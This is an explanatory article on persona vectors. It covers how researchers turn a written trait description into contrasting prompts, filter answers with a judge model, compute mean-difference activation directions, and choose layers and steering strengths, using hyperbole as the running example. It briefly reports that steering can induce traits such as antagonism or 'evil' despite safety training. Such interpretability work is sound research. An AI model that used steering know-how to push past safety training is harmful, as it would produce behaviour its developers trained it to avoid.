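# Finding behavioural directions in language models from written trait descriptions

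## Activation directions and where the method came from

A persona vector is a list of numbers that represents a behavioural trait, such as exaggeration or flattery, inside a large language model. Researchers build it from a written description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it or show its opposite. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction, and researchers subtract its average internal activity in the second set of answers from its average in the first to get the vector. Adding the vector to the model's internal activity as it writes should strengthen the trait, and comparing that activity with the vector should show how strongly the trait is already present.

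The method needs direct access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for others to download and run. Most of the models in these studies have about 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger models.

The running example is hyperbole. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, described it in one line: "use hyperbole, meaning lots of exaggeration, in the response". Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, wrote a longer description of the same trait, with extreme words and inflated stakes at the high end and a measured, proportionate tone at the low end. One of their test questions asks for advice for someone who has tripped in public and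 got straight back up. A model might answer in a measured tone that passers-by will have forgotten the fall within the hour, or it might exaggerate and call the fall the worst humiliation anyone has ever suffered.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "truthfulness", which splits into "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which does further computation. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, for example, Xu and Sun (2026) worked at layer 20 of 32 in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

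An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A 200-token answer therefore produces 200 such lists at every layer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) includes experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which each list has 1,600 entries. Researchers who study persona vectors look for patterns across the whole list and don't try to interpret each entry separately.

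Each layer reads the list of numbers it receives, computes something from it and adds the result to the list rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the stream at any layer equals the numbers that first encoded the token plus everything the model's components have added since.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons both add to the stream. Attention heads use information from the current token and the ones before it, while multi-layer perceptrons use only the current position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the equations for both. In the phrase "the river bank", the stream at "bank" starts with the same numbers whichever sense the word has. An attention head can then add information from "river", and from that layer on the stream can represent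 the riverside sense. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also add a vector to it, for example at layer 20, and every later layer then processes that vector along with the rest.

### Directions, and the assumption behind them

An activation with 1,600 entries is a point in a space with 1,600 axes. A direction is a vector in that space along which researchers expect some property to vary. The classic example comes from older models that gave each word one fixed list of numbers. In those models, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman" (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). About the same step therefore leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs, and that step is a direction for gender. Similarly, a hyperbole direction would lead from measured to exaggerated prose across whole answers, whatever the topic.

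The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The persona-vector method assumes that the model represents the described trait this way at the layer where the researcher extracts the vector.

The method needs only the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions. The strong version, that all features are, has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". They propose that any such claim should name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data used for the check. For hyperbole, the testable claim might be that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents exaggeration, as Subbiah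 and colleagues define it, along one direction at layer 20 over a stated set of answers. Finding this would not establish the same for sarcasm, or for hyperbole in another model.

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Much of the work they classify uses it to justify a linear tool, such as steering vectors, without testing it. The mathematical arguments they review don't justify most steering either, because they cover only a model's last layer and researchers mostly steer in the middle layers. It seems best to treat linearity as a working assumption that may not hold for every new trait.

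### Asking for a trait, adding it and reading it

A researcher can do three different things with hyperbole, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The simplest way to get a behaviour from a model is to ask for it. A system prompt is text that a model receives before the user's message, with standing instructions on how to respond, such as "Exaggerate wildly in every answer". Anyone who can write to the model can do this. The instruction changes only the model's input, which the model processes as it would any other text.

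Steering leaves the text alone and changes the computation. While the model generates an answer, the researcher adds a multiple of the hyperbole vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the activation at that layer, *v* is the vector, and α is the coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector steers the model toward the trait. A negative coefficient steers it away. Adding the vector doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding it. Subbiah and colleagues tune the layer and the coefficient for each trait, because steering too strongly can make the output incoherent.

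To read a direction, the researcher takes an activation that the model has produced normally and measures how far it lies along the direction, without changing anything. This measurement is called the projection. Zou and colleagues compute their version as a dot product, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and summing the results.

A toy example with two entries instead of 1,600 shows how the operations fit together. Let the hyperbole vector be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the current activation be (2, 1). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with a coefficient of 3 moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5. Steering along any vector of length 1, even a random one, raises the projection onto that vector by exactly the coefficient, so only the model's answers can show whether it now exaggerates.

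Success at one of these acts does not guarantee success at another. A model may exaggerate on request even though no single direction captures that behaviour. The projection may be high because the user's message is full of exaggeration, even when the model's reply is not exaggerated. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, since an observer can read off a feature that the model's later computation does not use. Zou and colleagues likewise treat a successful reading as evidence only of correlation, and require an intervention to support a causal claim. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also separates reading from intervention, calling them representation reading and representation control.

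The persona-vector method starts with asking, because the vector is computed from answers the model gives under instruction. Steering and reading then use that vector. If the model ignores or refuses the instruction, the researcher doesn't get the answers needed for the subtraction that produces the vector.

### From a pair of words to a written description

The subtraction is older than persona vectors. Between 2023 and 2025, the main change was in the material a researcher had to supply for it.

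Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, derives a direction from two short prompts. One of their pairs was "Love" and "Hate", and another was a sentence about constantly discussing weddings and its negation. They padded the two prompts to the same number of tokens, ran each through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. A pair for hyperbole might be "I exaggerate constantly" and "I do not exaggerate". The method takes almost no compute, but because the vector comes from a single pair, it includes any accidental difference between the two prompts along with the intended one.

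Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering later the same year. Their method used a set of contrasting stimuli and a template to put them in. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher used the template to instruct the model to consider the amount of that concept in a passage, then recorded the activation just before the model's answer. For what they called functions, such as honesty, the researcher wrote one prompt that required the function and a reference prompt that did not, then collected activations across the tokens of the response. This second design resembles the later method, which also uses two instructions and activations from whole responses. The later method averages the activations, whereas Zou and colleagues usually used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the paired differences varied most.

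Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, returned to plain subtraction with far more data. (Later papers usually cite this work as Rimsky et al., after the first author's earlier surname.) They used multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. In one question, the model must choose whether to consent to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran each question twice, once with each answer's letter attached, recorded the activation at the letter, and averaged the difference over many such pairs.

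The two texts in each pair differed in a single token, so most of what was unrelated to the behaviour cancelled out. However, the method needed a separate dataset for each behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues took most of theirs from existing collections of human-written questions and had GPT-4 generate the others. A dataset for hyperbole would have needed hundreds of questions, each with one exaggerated and one measured option.

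Chen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025 with a method they named persona vectors. Zeng and colleagues describe these as behavioural directions "built from natural-language trait descriptions". The researcher names the trait and describes it in a sentence or so, and a capable language model writes the rest of the material. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same pipeline to have a frontier model write five pairs of system prompts for each trait, one in each pair to encourage the trait and one to discourage it. In *PERSONA* (2026), a similar automated process also produces the questions and a rubric for scoring the answers.

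Researchers can now add a trait to a study by writing a sentence that describes it, so studies have come to include more traits. Panickssery and colleagues worked with seven behaviours. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 vectors, Zeng and colleagues compiled 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* began from a list of 240.

This convenience makes it harder to isolate the intended trait. Two answers written under opposite instructions differ in far more than one token, and Xu and Sun point out that the instructions themselves can differ in more than the concept the vector is named after. A model told to exaggerate may also write longer sentences, use more exclamation marks or adopt a chattier tone, and subtraction does not separate these changes from the intended one. Researchers now have to put much of the care that once went into building a dataset into writing a one-line description and checking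 the results.

Three questions remain. The first is how a researcher gets from the sentence about hyperbole to a direction, and which choices along the way affect the result. The second is which behaviours resist the procedure, whether because the model refuses to show them, already shows them, or responds only weakly to steering. The third is how widely a result applies. A vector that Subbiah and colleagues extract from answers to short questions about exercise or a good cup of coffee still needs to be tested on emails and summaries, in other models, and against traits similar to the one it is named after.

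## From a trait description to contrasting answers

The first half of the procedure, from the trait description to the two sets of answers, uses three language models. A capable model writes the prompts, the model under study answers them, and a third model judges the answers. Only the model under study has to be open-weight, because the researcher records its activations. The other two are usually commercial models.

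### Writing the instructions, questions and rubric

The researcher puts the trait's name and description into a template and sends it to the prompt-writing model. The template in *The Assistant Axis*, for example, begins with a request for the five pairs of instructions, each covering a different aspect of the trait. The negative instruction in each pair is for the studied model to avoid the trait "and instead exhibit the opposing behavior". The second request is for 40 questions that might bring the trait out, and the last is for a rubric, the scoring guide that the judge later receives with each question and answer.

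A writing model given Subbiah and colleagues' one-line description of hyperbole might produce something like the following. These examples illustrate the format, and no study used them.

- Positive instruction: "Exaggerate in every answer. Present ordinary things as the best or worst of their kind, and treat small matters as if everything depended on them."
- Negative instruction: "Keep every answer in proportion. Describe things at their actual size, and do not overstate how good, bad or important they are."
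- Question: "What should someone look for when buying an umbrella?"
- Question: "How does a public library decide which books to keep?"
- Rubric: "Score the answer from 0 to 100 for hyperbole, meaning deliberate overstatement. Give 0 if every claim is in proportion, about 50 if clear overstatements sit among measured sentences, and 100 if the answer overstates throughout. Enthusiasm alone does not count. If the model refused to answer, write REFUSAL."

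The real material in *PERSONA* is similar. The paper covers ten traits, the two ends of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. One is "consistent", the low end of openness. For this trait, the writing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced a positive instruction to favour traditional and established methods and a negative instruction to favour novel ones. The questions included how a teacher should design a curriculum and how to organise a team project's workflow. The rubric had a scale from 0 to 100 and a separate label for refusals.

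The negative instruction matters as much as the positive one, because the vector runs from one to the other. The opposite of hyperbole could be a proportionate tone, as in the illustration above, or understatement, such as calling a house fire a slight inconvenience. If the vector started from understatement, ordinary prose would fall somewhere along it instead of at its start. The one-line description leaves this choice to the writing model, but the longer description by Zeng and colleagues specifies a measured tone at the low end.

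In the empathy pair from *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), the negative instruction goes beyond a lack of empathy. The positive instruction is to show deep understanding and compassion, while the negative one is to be detached, focus only on facts and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. A reply can lack empathy without dismissing anyone's feelings, and a factual reply need not be cold, so the resulting vector may contain some hostility and factual style along with empathy.

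### Why the questions should be neutral

The choice of questions matters even though the studied model answers the same ones under both instructions. The subtraction should remove whatever the umbrella question contributes to both the exaggerated and the measured answers, but this works only if the questions leave both kinds of answer open.

A question such as "Tell me about the most incredible meal anyone has ever eaten" already asks for exaggeration, so the model will probably exaggerate under the negative instruction too, and the two answers will differ less than they should. A question with only one short answer, such as "What is the boiling point of water?", leaves the model little room to exaggerate under either instruction.

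The questions should also cover a range of subjects. If every question were about football, the exaggerated answers would mention greatest goals and historic defeats, while the measured ones would not. The subtraction would then give a direction for exaggerating about football, and nobody could tell from these answers how much of it reflected exaggeration in general. Subbiah and colleagues paired their instructions with questions across many subjects so that the vectors would not depend on content.

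A neutral question should still be relevant to the trait. For empathy, Karny and colleagues asked, among other questions, how the model would support a close friend who had just lost their job. The situation is emotional, but the question doesn't specify a warm or a cold answer. The same question would be a poor choice for a trait such as using bullet points. It would also be awkward for hyperbole, since losing a job is serious enough that strong language about it may be accurate. Zeng and colleagues' request for advice about tripping in public is better for hyperbole, because overstatement is easy to recognise when the mishap is small.

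### Why the studied model writes its own answers

Researchers have a model with 7 billion parameters write the answers, even though a commercial model would probably write better hyperbole. Subbiah and colleagues explain that they need the activations from the moment of writing, which outside researchers can't record for Claude. Even if they could, they couldn't add Claude's activations to Qwen's or subtract them, because the two are different models.

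A researcher could get around this by feeding Qwen exaggerated answers that Claude had written and recording Qwen's activations as it processed them. But the aim is to find how Qwen's internal state differs when Qwen itself is exaggerating, and activations from text that Qwen might never have written are only indirect evidence of that.

Running one model's answers through another sometimes works. *The Assistant Axis* took answers that the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 27B gave while playing various characters, and ran them through the base version, which had not had that training. The main dimensions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two versions. But the instruction-trained version was built from the base version, so this is weak evidence about whether feeding Claude's prose to Qwen would work.

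Having the model write its own answers also makes the direction harder to reproduce. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares several ways of finding a direction and points out that persona vectors are the only method in which the direction depends on text the model generates. The other methods run the model over fixed text, so anyone with the text and the model can reproduce the input exactly. With persona vectors, the prompts alone don't determine which answers enter the subtraction. Two models given the same instruction to exaggerate will produce different answers, and one may hardly exaggerate at all.

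*PERSONA* and most other studies use models trained to follow instructions. A base model lacks this training and may continue the text of an instruction instead of obeying it, so it needs a different format. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces each instruction with a description of a character named Alex. For the trait "evil", one description says that Alex calmly plans to cause harm, and its counterpart says that he is guided by a strong ethical compass. Each question becomes a situation that begins "If Alex", and the model continues the passage. The study otherwise follows the usual design, with five pairs of descriptions, 20 questions for extraction and 20 different ones for evaluation. However, the model is writing a story about someone with the trait, and it may represent that differently from having the trait itself.

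### What the judge keeps

Models don't always follow the instructions. They may refuse a positive instruction, especially for harmful traits, or begin an answer with one exaggerated sentence and then return to their usual tone. The judge is meant to remove these answers before the subtraction.

Researchers usually keep an answer to a positive instruction only if it scores above 50 for the trait, and an answer to a negative instruction only if it scores below 50. Karny et al. and Subbiah et al. both used this rule with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Four invented answers to the umbrella question, with invented scores, show how the rule works.

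| Instruction | Answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate | "Choose wrongly and the first drizzle will end life as you know it." | 92 | Keep |
| Exaggerate | "Great question! I love umbrellas! Look for a sturdy frame." | 20 | Discard |
| Keep in proportion | "Look for a sturdy frame and a canopy wide enough for your shoulders." | 3 | Keep |
| Keep in proportion | "A sturdy frame is the single most important thing you will ever buy." | 70 | Discard |

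Without the filter, the average for hyperbole would include the enthusiastic answer in the second row, and the average for measured prose would include the overstatement in the fourth. Both answers would pull the two averages closer together.

The rule is lenient near the middle of the scale. An answer that scores 51 under the positive instruction and one that scores 49 under the negative instruction both pass, although their scores are only 2 points apart. *The Assistant Axis* uses a stricter rule for its traits and requires the two scores to differ by at least 50 points, so an answer that scores 51 would need a counterpart that scores 1 or less.

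Wu and Henriksson (2026) added a test of coherence in *Persona Matters*, a study of how steering affects the writing and marking of short school answers. They kept an answer only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. For the negative instructions, this presumably means showing the opposite trait. The coherence test would remove an ungrammatical string of superlatives even if it scored 90 for hyperbole.

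Filtering can also reintroduce differences in topic that the neutral questions kept out of the vector. Suppose the model gives ten exaggerated and ten measured answers to each of the umbrella and library questions. Nine exaggerated umbrella answers, one exaggerated library answer and all 20 measured answers pass the filter. Umbrella answers now make up 90% of the positive set but 50% of the negative set, so the subtraction leaves some of the umbrella topic in the hyperbole vector. A researcher can prevent this by discarding each measured answer whose exaggerated partner failed, though this makes the set smaller.

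### How the published versions differ

The name "persona-vector method" covers several procedures. The risk-taking paper describes the original by Chen and colleagues. For each trait, a strong model wrote five pairs of instructions, 40 questions and a rubric. The researchers used half of the questions for extraction and held back the rest for evaluation, and sampled ten answers for each combination of instruction and question. The ten answers differ because models usually choose each token partly at random. With these numbers, the extraction questions alone would give 2,000 answers per trait before filtering.

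The versions below all use five positive and five negative instructions for each trait. They differ in the number of questions and in the rule for keeping answers.

| Study | Questions for extraction | Combinations of instruction and question | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 200 | Score matches the instruction |
| Karny and colleagues | 40 | 400 | Above 50 or below 50 |
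| Wu and Henriksson | 20 | 200 | At least 50 for trait and coherence |
| *The Assistant Axis* | 240, shared by all traits | 2,400 | Scores at least 50 points apart |
| *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* | 12, shared by all traits | 120 | All |

Karny and colleagues wanted an interface to show people what personality their chatbot instructions were likely to produce. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that could respond quickly enough for this. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the prompts, and Llama answered each combination of prompt and question once, giving 400 answers per trait. They used all 40 questions for extraction, which left none for testing.

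The risk-taking paper uses the simplest method. It puts each trait into five fixed templates instead of having a model write new instructions, and it uses fixed questions so that the persona vector can be compared with directions from other methods. For each combination of instruction and question, it takes a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and it does no filtering. The paper presents the single answer and the lack of filtering as simplifications with drawbacks. Without a judge, an answer in which the model ignored the instruction counts as much as any other.

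Subbiah and colleagues report 125 questions for each trait, 100 answers to each question and 5,000 answers in total before filtering, but 125 times 100 is 12,500. Anyone repeating their study would do better to take the counts from their released code.

Using the same questions for every trait makes the vectors easier to compare, because they all come from answers on the same topics. But a question that elicits impolite answers may not elicit conscientious ones. *The Assistant Axis* compensates by using 240 questions, which are likely to include some that suit any given trait, whereas a set of twelve may not.

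The *PERSONA* study tested whether the writing model has to be a strong one. The researchers had four models write the opposed instructions, extracted vectors with each set and used those vectors to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then measured the steered model's personality with PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions that another group had published. The benchmark's judge scores each end of a dimension from 1 to 5, and the study adds the two scores, so the highest possible total is 10.

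| Model that wrote the instructions | Mean score on PersonalityBench |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

The scores fall slightly as the writer model gets smaller. Even with the weakest writer, the method did better than activation addition (8.20) and a prompt with a single adjective (8.39). A researcher without access to a commercial model can apparently still use the method.

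The result has limits, though. The Big Five are among the most written-about traits in psychology, so even a very small model has probably seen many descriptions of outgoing people and could write a passable instruction from the trait's name alone. A newly defined trait would be a harder test. The experiment also gave every writer the same trait descriptions, so it shows that the method works with a weak writer but doesn't test whether it works with a poor description.

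### One description, used three times

The trait description shapes the instructions, the questions and the rubric. *PERSONA*, for example, describes its "consistent" trait as a preference for routine, tradition and "established methods". This differs from the everyday meaning, which is that a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question twice. The positive instruction and the rubric both repeat the phrase "established methods", and the questions cover topics where such methods exist, such as business strategy and home decoration.

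Steering with this vector raised the judge's score for "consistent" from 51.1 to 79.5, but the rubric measures only how conventional the answers are. The study defines its terms, so the label is not a mistake, though someone who saw only the name and the score could easily conclude that the vector makes a model's answers more uniform.

Now suppose that the writing model misinterprets "lots of exaggeration" as lots of enthusiasm. The positive instructions call for excitement, the questions are about things people love, and the rubric gives 100 to an answer that is enthusiastic throughout. "I love umbrellas!" now passes the filter. A furious complaint that a broken umbrella has destroyed civilisation is hyperbole, but it isn't enthusiastic, so the judge gives it a low score and the filter removes it. The subtraction therefore produces a vector for enthusiasm instead of exaggeration.

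The usual test would not reveal the error, because the judge uses the same mistaken rubric. The researcher steers the model, asks it the held-back questions and has the judge score the answers. The steered answers are effusive, so they score higher, and the researcher reports a working hyperbole vector. Holding back half the questions guards against a vector that works only on the questions that produced it, but not against a misunderstanding in the rubric.

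The filter therefore removes answers that don't fit the rubric, such as refusals, half-hearted attempts and lapses into the wrong tone, but it can't detect whether the rubric describes the trait correctly. If the rubric is wrong, a stricter filter removes more of the answers that the researcher wanted.

The questions, instructions and rubric should all use the same understanding of the trait, and the template that *The Assistant Axis* provides for character roles tells the writing model to ensure this. If the instructions called for exaggeration but the rubric gave high scores to enthusiasm, the filter would select for a different trait from the one in the instructions and keep an odd mixture of answers. But the same requirement also spreads any misreading of the trait to all three parts.

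Karny and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini as the judge partly because a Claude model had written their prompts, and they wanted to avoid the biases of a model that grades its own work. Using another company's model can help with that, but if the judge works from a rubric that the first model wrote, it will still apply the first model's reading of the trait, perhaps very accurately. Agreement between judges, or between judges and people who use the same rubric, has the same limitation.

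The Neural Transparency study shows how the overlap can arise even without a shared rubric. To test their vectors, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write 25 new chatbot instructions for each trait, five at each of five levels of strength. They checked whether the projection onto the vector rose with the level. For empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, the level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the projection. For hallucination (making up information), it accounted for only 34%, which they attributed to the difficulty of producing that behaviour on demand. They also suspected that refusals had reduced the amount of data for the safety-related traits.

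These figures show that the vectors track something, but it may partly be Haiku's own idea of each trait, because Haiku also wrote the instructions that produced the vectors. If Haiku thought of sociality as chattiness, both the vector and the test would reflect that, and they would still match well. The researchers also used these 25 prompts to choose the layer with the best fit, which probably makes the fit look somewhat better than it is.

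A better check uses a measure that someone else designed. *PERSONA* also used PersonalityBench, and the results did not always agree with those from its own rubrics. For low agreeableness, which the study calls "self-interested", steering raised the score on the generated rubric only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100. On PersonalityBench, which calls the same trait "antagonistic", the steered model scored 4.75 out of 5. *PERSONA* attributes the low rubric score to safety training, which makes the trait harder to induce, and presents the high PersonalityBench score as evidence that steering can overcome such training.

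The two tests used different models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct), questions and rubrics, so we can't tell from these numbers which difference mattered. The rubric may have mattered because the study's description of "self-interested" combines competitiveness, scepticism, directness and independence, and an answer could easily show some of these and not others. A low score might mean that the trait was hard to induce in the model, or that the rubric called for a combination its answers rarely contained.

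Some traits, such as hyperbole, have no outside benchmark. The researcher can still read 20 or 30 of the answers that passed the filter and compare them with the original description, without looking at the rubric. If half of them are cheerful but not exaggerated, the rubric needs rewriting before anyone computes a vector.

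## From contrasting answers to a direction

After filtering, the researcher has two sets of answers from the same model, one exaggerated and one measured. The researcher averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector. This calculation is simple enough to do by hand when the activations have two entries. Choosing which tokens to average, which layer to use and how strongly to steer is harder.

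### The mean difference

The researcher first needs activations from every answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies traits such as altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, gets them by running the model over each finished answer and recording every layer. The researcher then averages the activations from each answer into one per layer. Zeng and colleagues then compute the persona vector at layer *l* as

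*v*ₗ = (1/*n*⁺) Σ⁺ *h*ₗ(*x*) − (1/*n*⁻) Σ⁻ *h*ₗ(*x*)

Here *h*ₗ(*x*) is the average activation of answer *x* at layer *l*. The first sum runs over the *n*⁺ answers that show the trait, and the second over the *n*⁻ answers that don't. Each layer's vector is therefore the average activation for the exaggerated answers minus the average for the measured ones.

Averaging within each answer first gives every answer the same weight. Without that step, a 400-token answer would count eight times as much as a 50-token one.

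*Persona Vectors in Games* uses a slightly different formula, averaging the difference between each positive answer and the negative answer to the same question. It keeps a pair only if both answers pass the filter, which prevents uneven filtering from reintroducing the umbrella topic into the hyperbole vector. When all pairs are complete, the two versions give the same vector.

Neither version works if one set is empty. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* had this problem with two early checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, saved during training. The answers meant to be "evil" were incoherent after 4.19 billion tokens of training text, and coherent but not evil after 8.39 billion. The study has no vector for either checkpoint because there were no positive answers to average.

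### What the subtraction removes and what it leaves

Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of contributions from the topic, the trait and the wording of the answer. The topic cancels if both sets cover the same questions equally. Wording differences that vary randomly from answer to answer matter less as the number of answers grows. The result contains whatever differs consistently between the two sets.

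*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses unusually clean contrasts. For each concept, a language model supplied 100 subjects for a fixed sentence template, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Only the last word differs within each pair, so the vector can pick up very little besides the emotion.

Whole answers are much messier, and any habit that accompanies exaggeration on every topic, such as extra exclamation marks, stays in the vector. More data doesn't fix this. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example pair for formality that contrasts a prompt for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with one for a text to a friend about the quarter. The two differ in genre and audience as well as formality, and a thousand such pairs would only give a very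 precise estimate of that mixture. Even a vector free of such mixtures may not be the only one that produces its effect.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has two entries and four answers pass the filter. Averaged over tokens, the activations are (3, 1) and (5, 1) for the two exaggerated answers, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) for the two measured ones.

The exaggerated answers average (4, 1) and the measured ones (1, 2). The hyperbole vector is (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). Its length is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, which is also the distance between the two averages.

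Steering from the measured average with a coefficient of 2 gives (1, 2) + 2 × (3, −1) = (7, 0). A coefficient of 1 would give the exaggerated average, so a coefficient of 2 moves twice as far in the same direction.

This vector's length is not 1, so the projection is the dot product divided by the length. For a new answer at (3, 1), this is (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / 3.16, or about 2.53. This number is hard to interpret without comparing it to the projections of other answers.

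| Activation | Projection |
|---|---|
| Average measured answer, (1, 2) | 0.32 |
| New answer, (3, 1) | 2.53 |
| Average exaggerated answer, (4, 1) | 3.48 |
| Steered activation, (7, 0) | 6.64 |

The new answer is about 70% of the way from the measured average to the exaggerated one. The steered activation is well outside the range of the original answers. The most extreme of those, (5, 1), has a projection of 4.43. The model produced no activations like the steered one while it was following instructions, which may partly explain why strong steering makes text incoherent.

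The −1 in the vector comes entirely from the measured answer at (1, 3). If that answer was a fluke and 99 further measured answers all came out at (1, 1), with the exaggerated average unchanged, the −1 would shrink to about −0.02. If half of all measured answers really do have a 3 in the second entry, the −1 will remain however many answers the researcher collects. Two answers on each side are too few to tell which is true.

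### Which tokens to average

The formula above averages over the answer, but Wu and Henriksson also computed vectors for each trait from the average over the prompt and from the prompt's last token. They used the answer version in their experiments.

The last token of the prompt is a reasonable place to take the activation, because by then the model has processed the whole instruction and is about to start writing. However, this activation reflects the answer the model is set up to produce, and the model may begin as instructed and then return to its usual tone.

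A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) supports averaging over the model's own tokens. It used a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters. In one condition, the model answered as a character called Aura. In the other, the experimenters kept it in the assistant persona by limiting its activations along that direction, but only while it was generating. The activations on the user's messages looked much the same in both conditions. If that holds more generally, averaging over the user's messages would mostly add material unrelated to the persona. The paper calls the experiment preliminary.

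Averaging over an answer dilutes anything that happens in only a few tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) makes this point about averages in general and compares averaging with using the last token and with max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each entry across all tokens. In its tests of how much a text concerned environmental, social or governance matters, the last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the social and governance tasks. Hyperbole throughout an answer will move the average a lot, but a single "catastrophic" in 200 measured tokens will barely move it.

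*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compared three choices at layer 20 and found that averaging over the whole input steered more strongly than using the last token or only the tokens of the persona instruction. All three use text given to the model rather than text it wrote, so the comparison doesn't bear directly on persona vectors. I know of no sign in these results that one choice is always best, so a study should state which one it used.

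The researcher also has to decide where to add the vector. Zeng and colleagues add it on every forward pass, and *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) adds it at each step of generation. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, add theirs only at the final token of the input, but at all layers. The total size of the intervention can therefore differ greatly between two studies that report the same coefficient.

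### Which layer to use

Most studies choose a layer near the middle of the model. The usual explanation is that early layers are still processing what the words mean and the last layers are close to predicting the next word, so the middle layers represent broader properties such as tone.

Zeng and colleagues tried several layers for each trait and found that the best ones were close together. In Qwen3-8B, layer 20 was most often the best. *Persona Vectors in Games* also uses layer 20, out of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B, because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret. Wu and Henriksson picked a layer near the midpoint of each model (20 for Qwen3-4B, 32 for Qwen3-32B and 12 for gpt-oss-20b) and used it for all seven traits.

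Using a single layer for all traits saves a great deal of computation and leaves less room for picking flattering results, but a trait may look weak only because its best layer is elsewhere. Frising and Balcells, using the larger Llama 3.3 70B, saw no systematic difference when they steered at different layers, though reading worked best in the middle to late layers. So the best layer for reading a trait may not be the only good one for steering it.

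### How far to push

Researchers can keep the mean difference at its original length or rescale it to length 1. Wu and Henriksson kept the raw vectors. *PERSONA* rescales its vectors, mainly to keep the model stable when combining several traits.

In the two-dimensional example, a coefficient of 2 moves the activation by 6.32 with the raw vector. With the rescaled vector, it moves the activation by 2, from (1, 2) to about (2.9, 1.4). The raw vector has a natural unit, since a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by the distance between the two averages. But traits whose answers differ more get a stronger push at the same coefficient. Rescaling makes the push equal for every trait but discards how far apart the answers were. *PERSONA* also keeps its coefficients between −2 and 2 and, by default, ignores any with an absolute value below 0.5.

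A coefficient that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large produces nonsense. Zeng and colleagues test strengths from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Frising and Balcells found that the text turned to gibberish above 0.4. These numbers don't show which model is more fragile, because Frising and Balcells calculate their vectors differently and add them at every layer.

A common way to tune the coefficient is to score the output on several scales and combine the scores. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tries 20 strengths on 20 instructions and rates how well the answers express the concept, how well they follow the instruction and how fluent they are. It then picks the strength with the highest harmonic mean:

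score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose each rating runs from 0 to 2, as is usual for this measure. Wildly exaggerated answers that score 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0.5 for fluency have an ordinary mean of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of only 1. A zero on any scale makes the whole score zero, so a string of superlatives that ignores the question can't get the top score.

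*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the trait score only over answers that score above 40 for coherence. This keeps gibberish out of the average, but a coefficient that made nine in ten answers incoherent could still get a high average from the rest. To interpret the average, readers also need to know the share of answers that passed.

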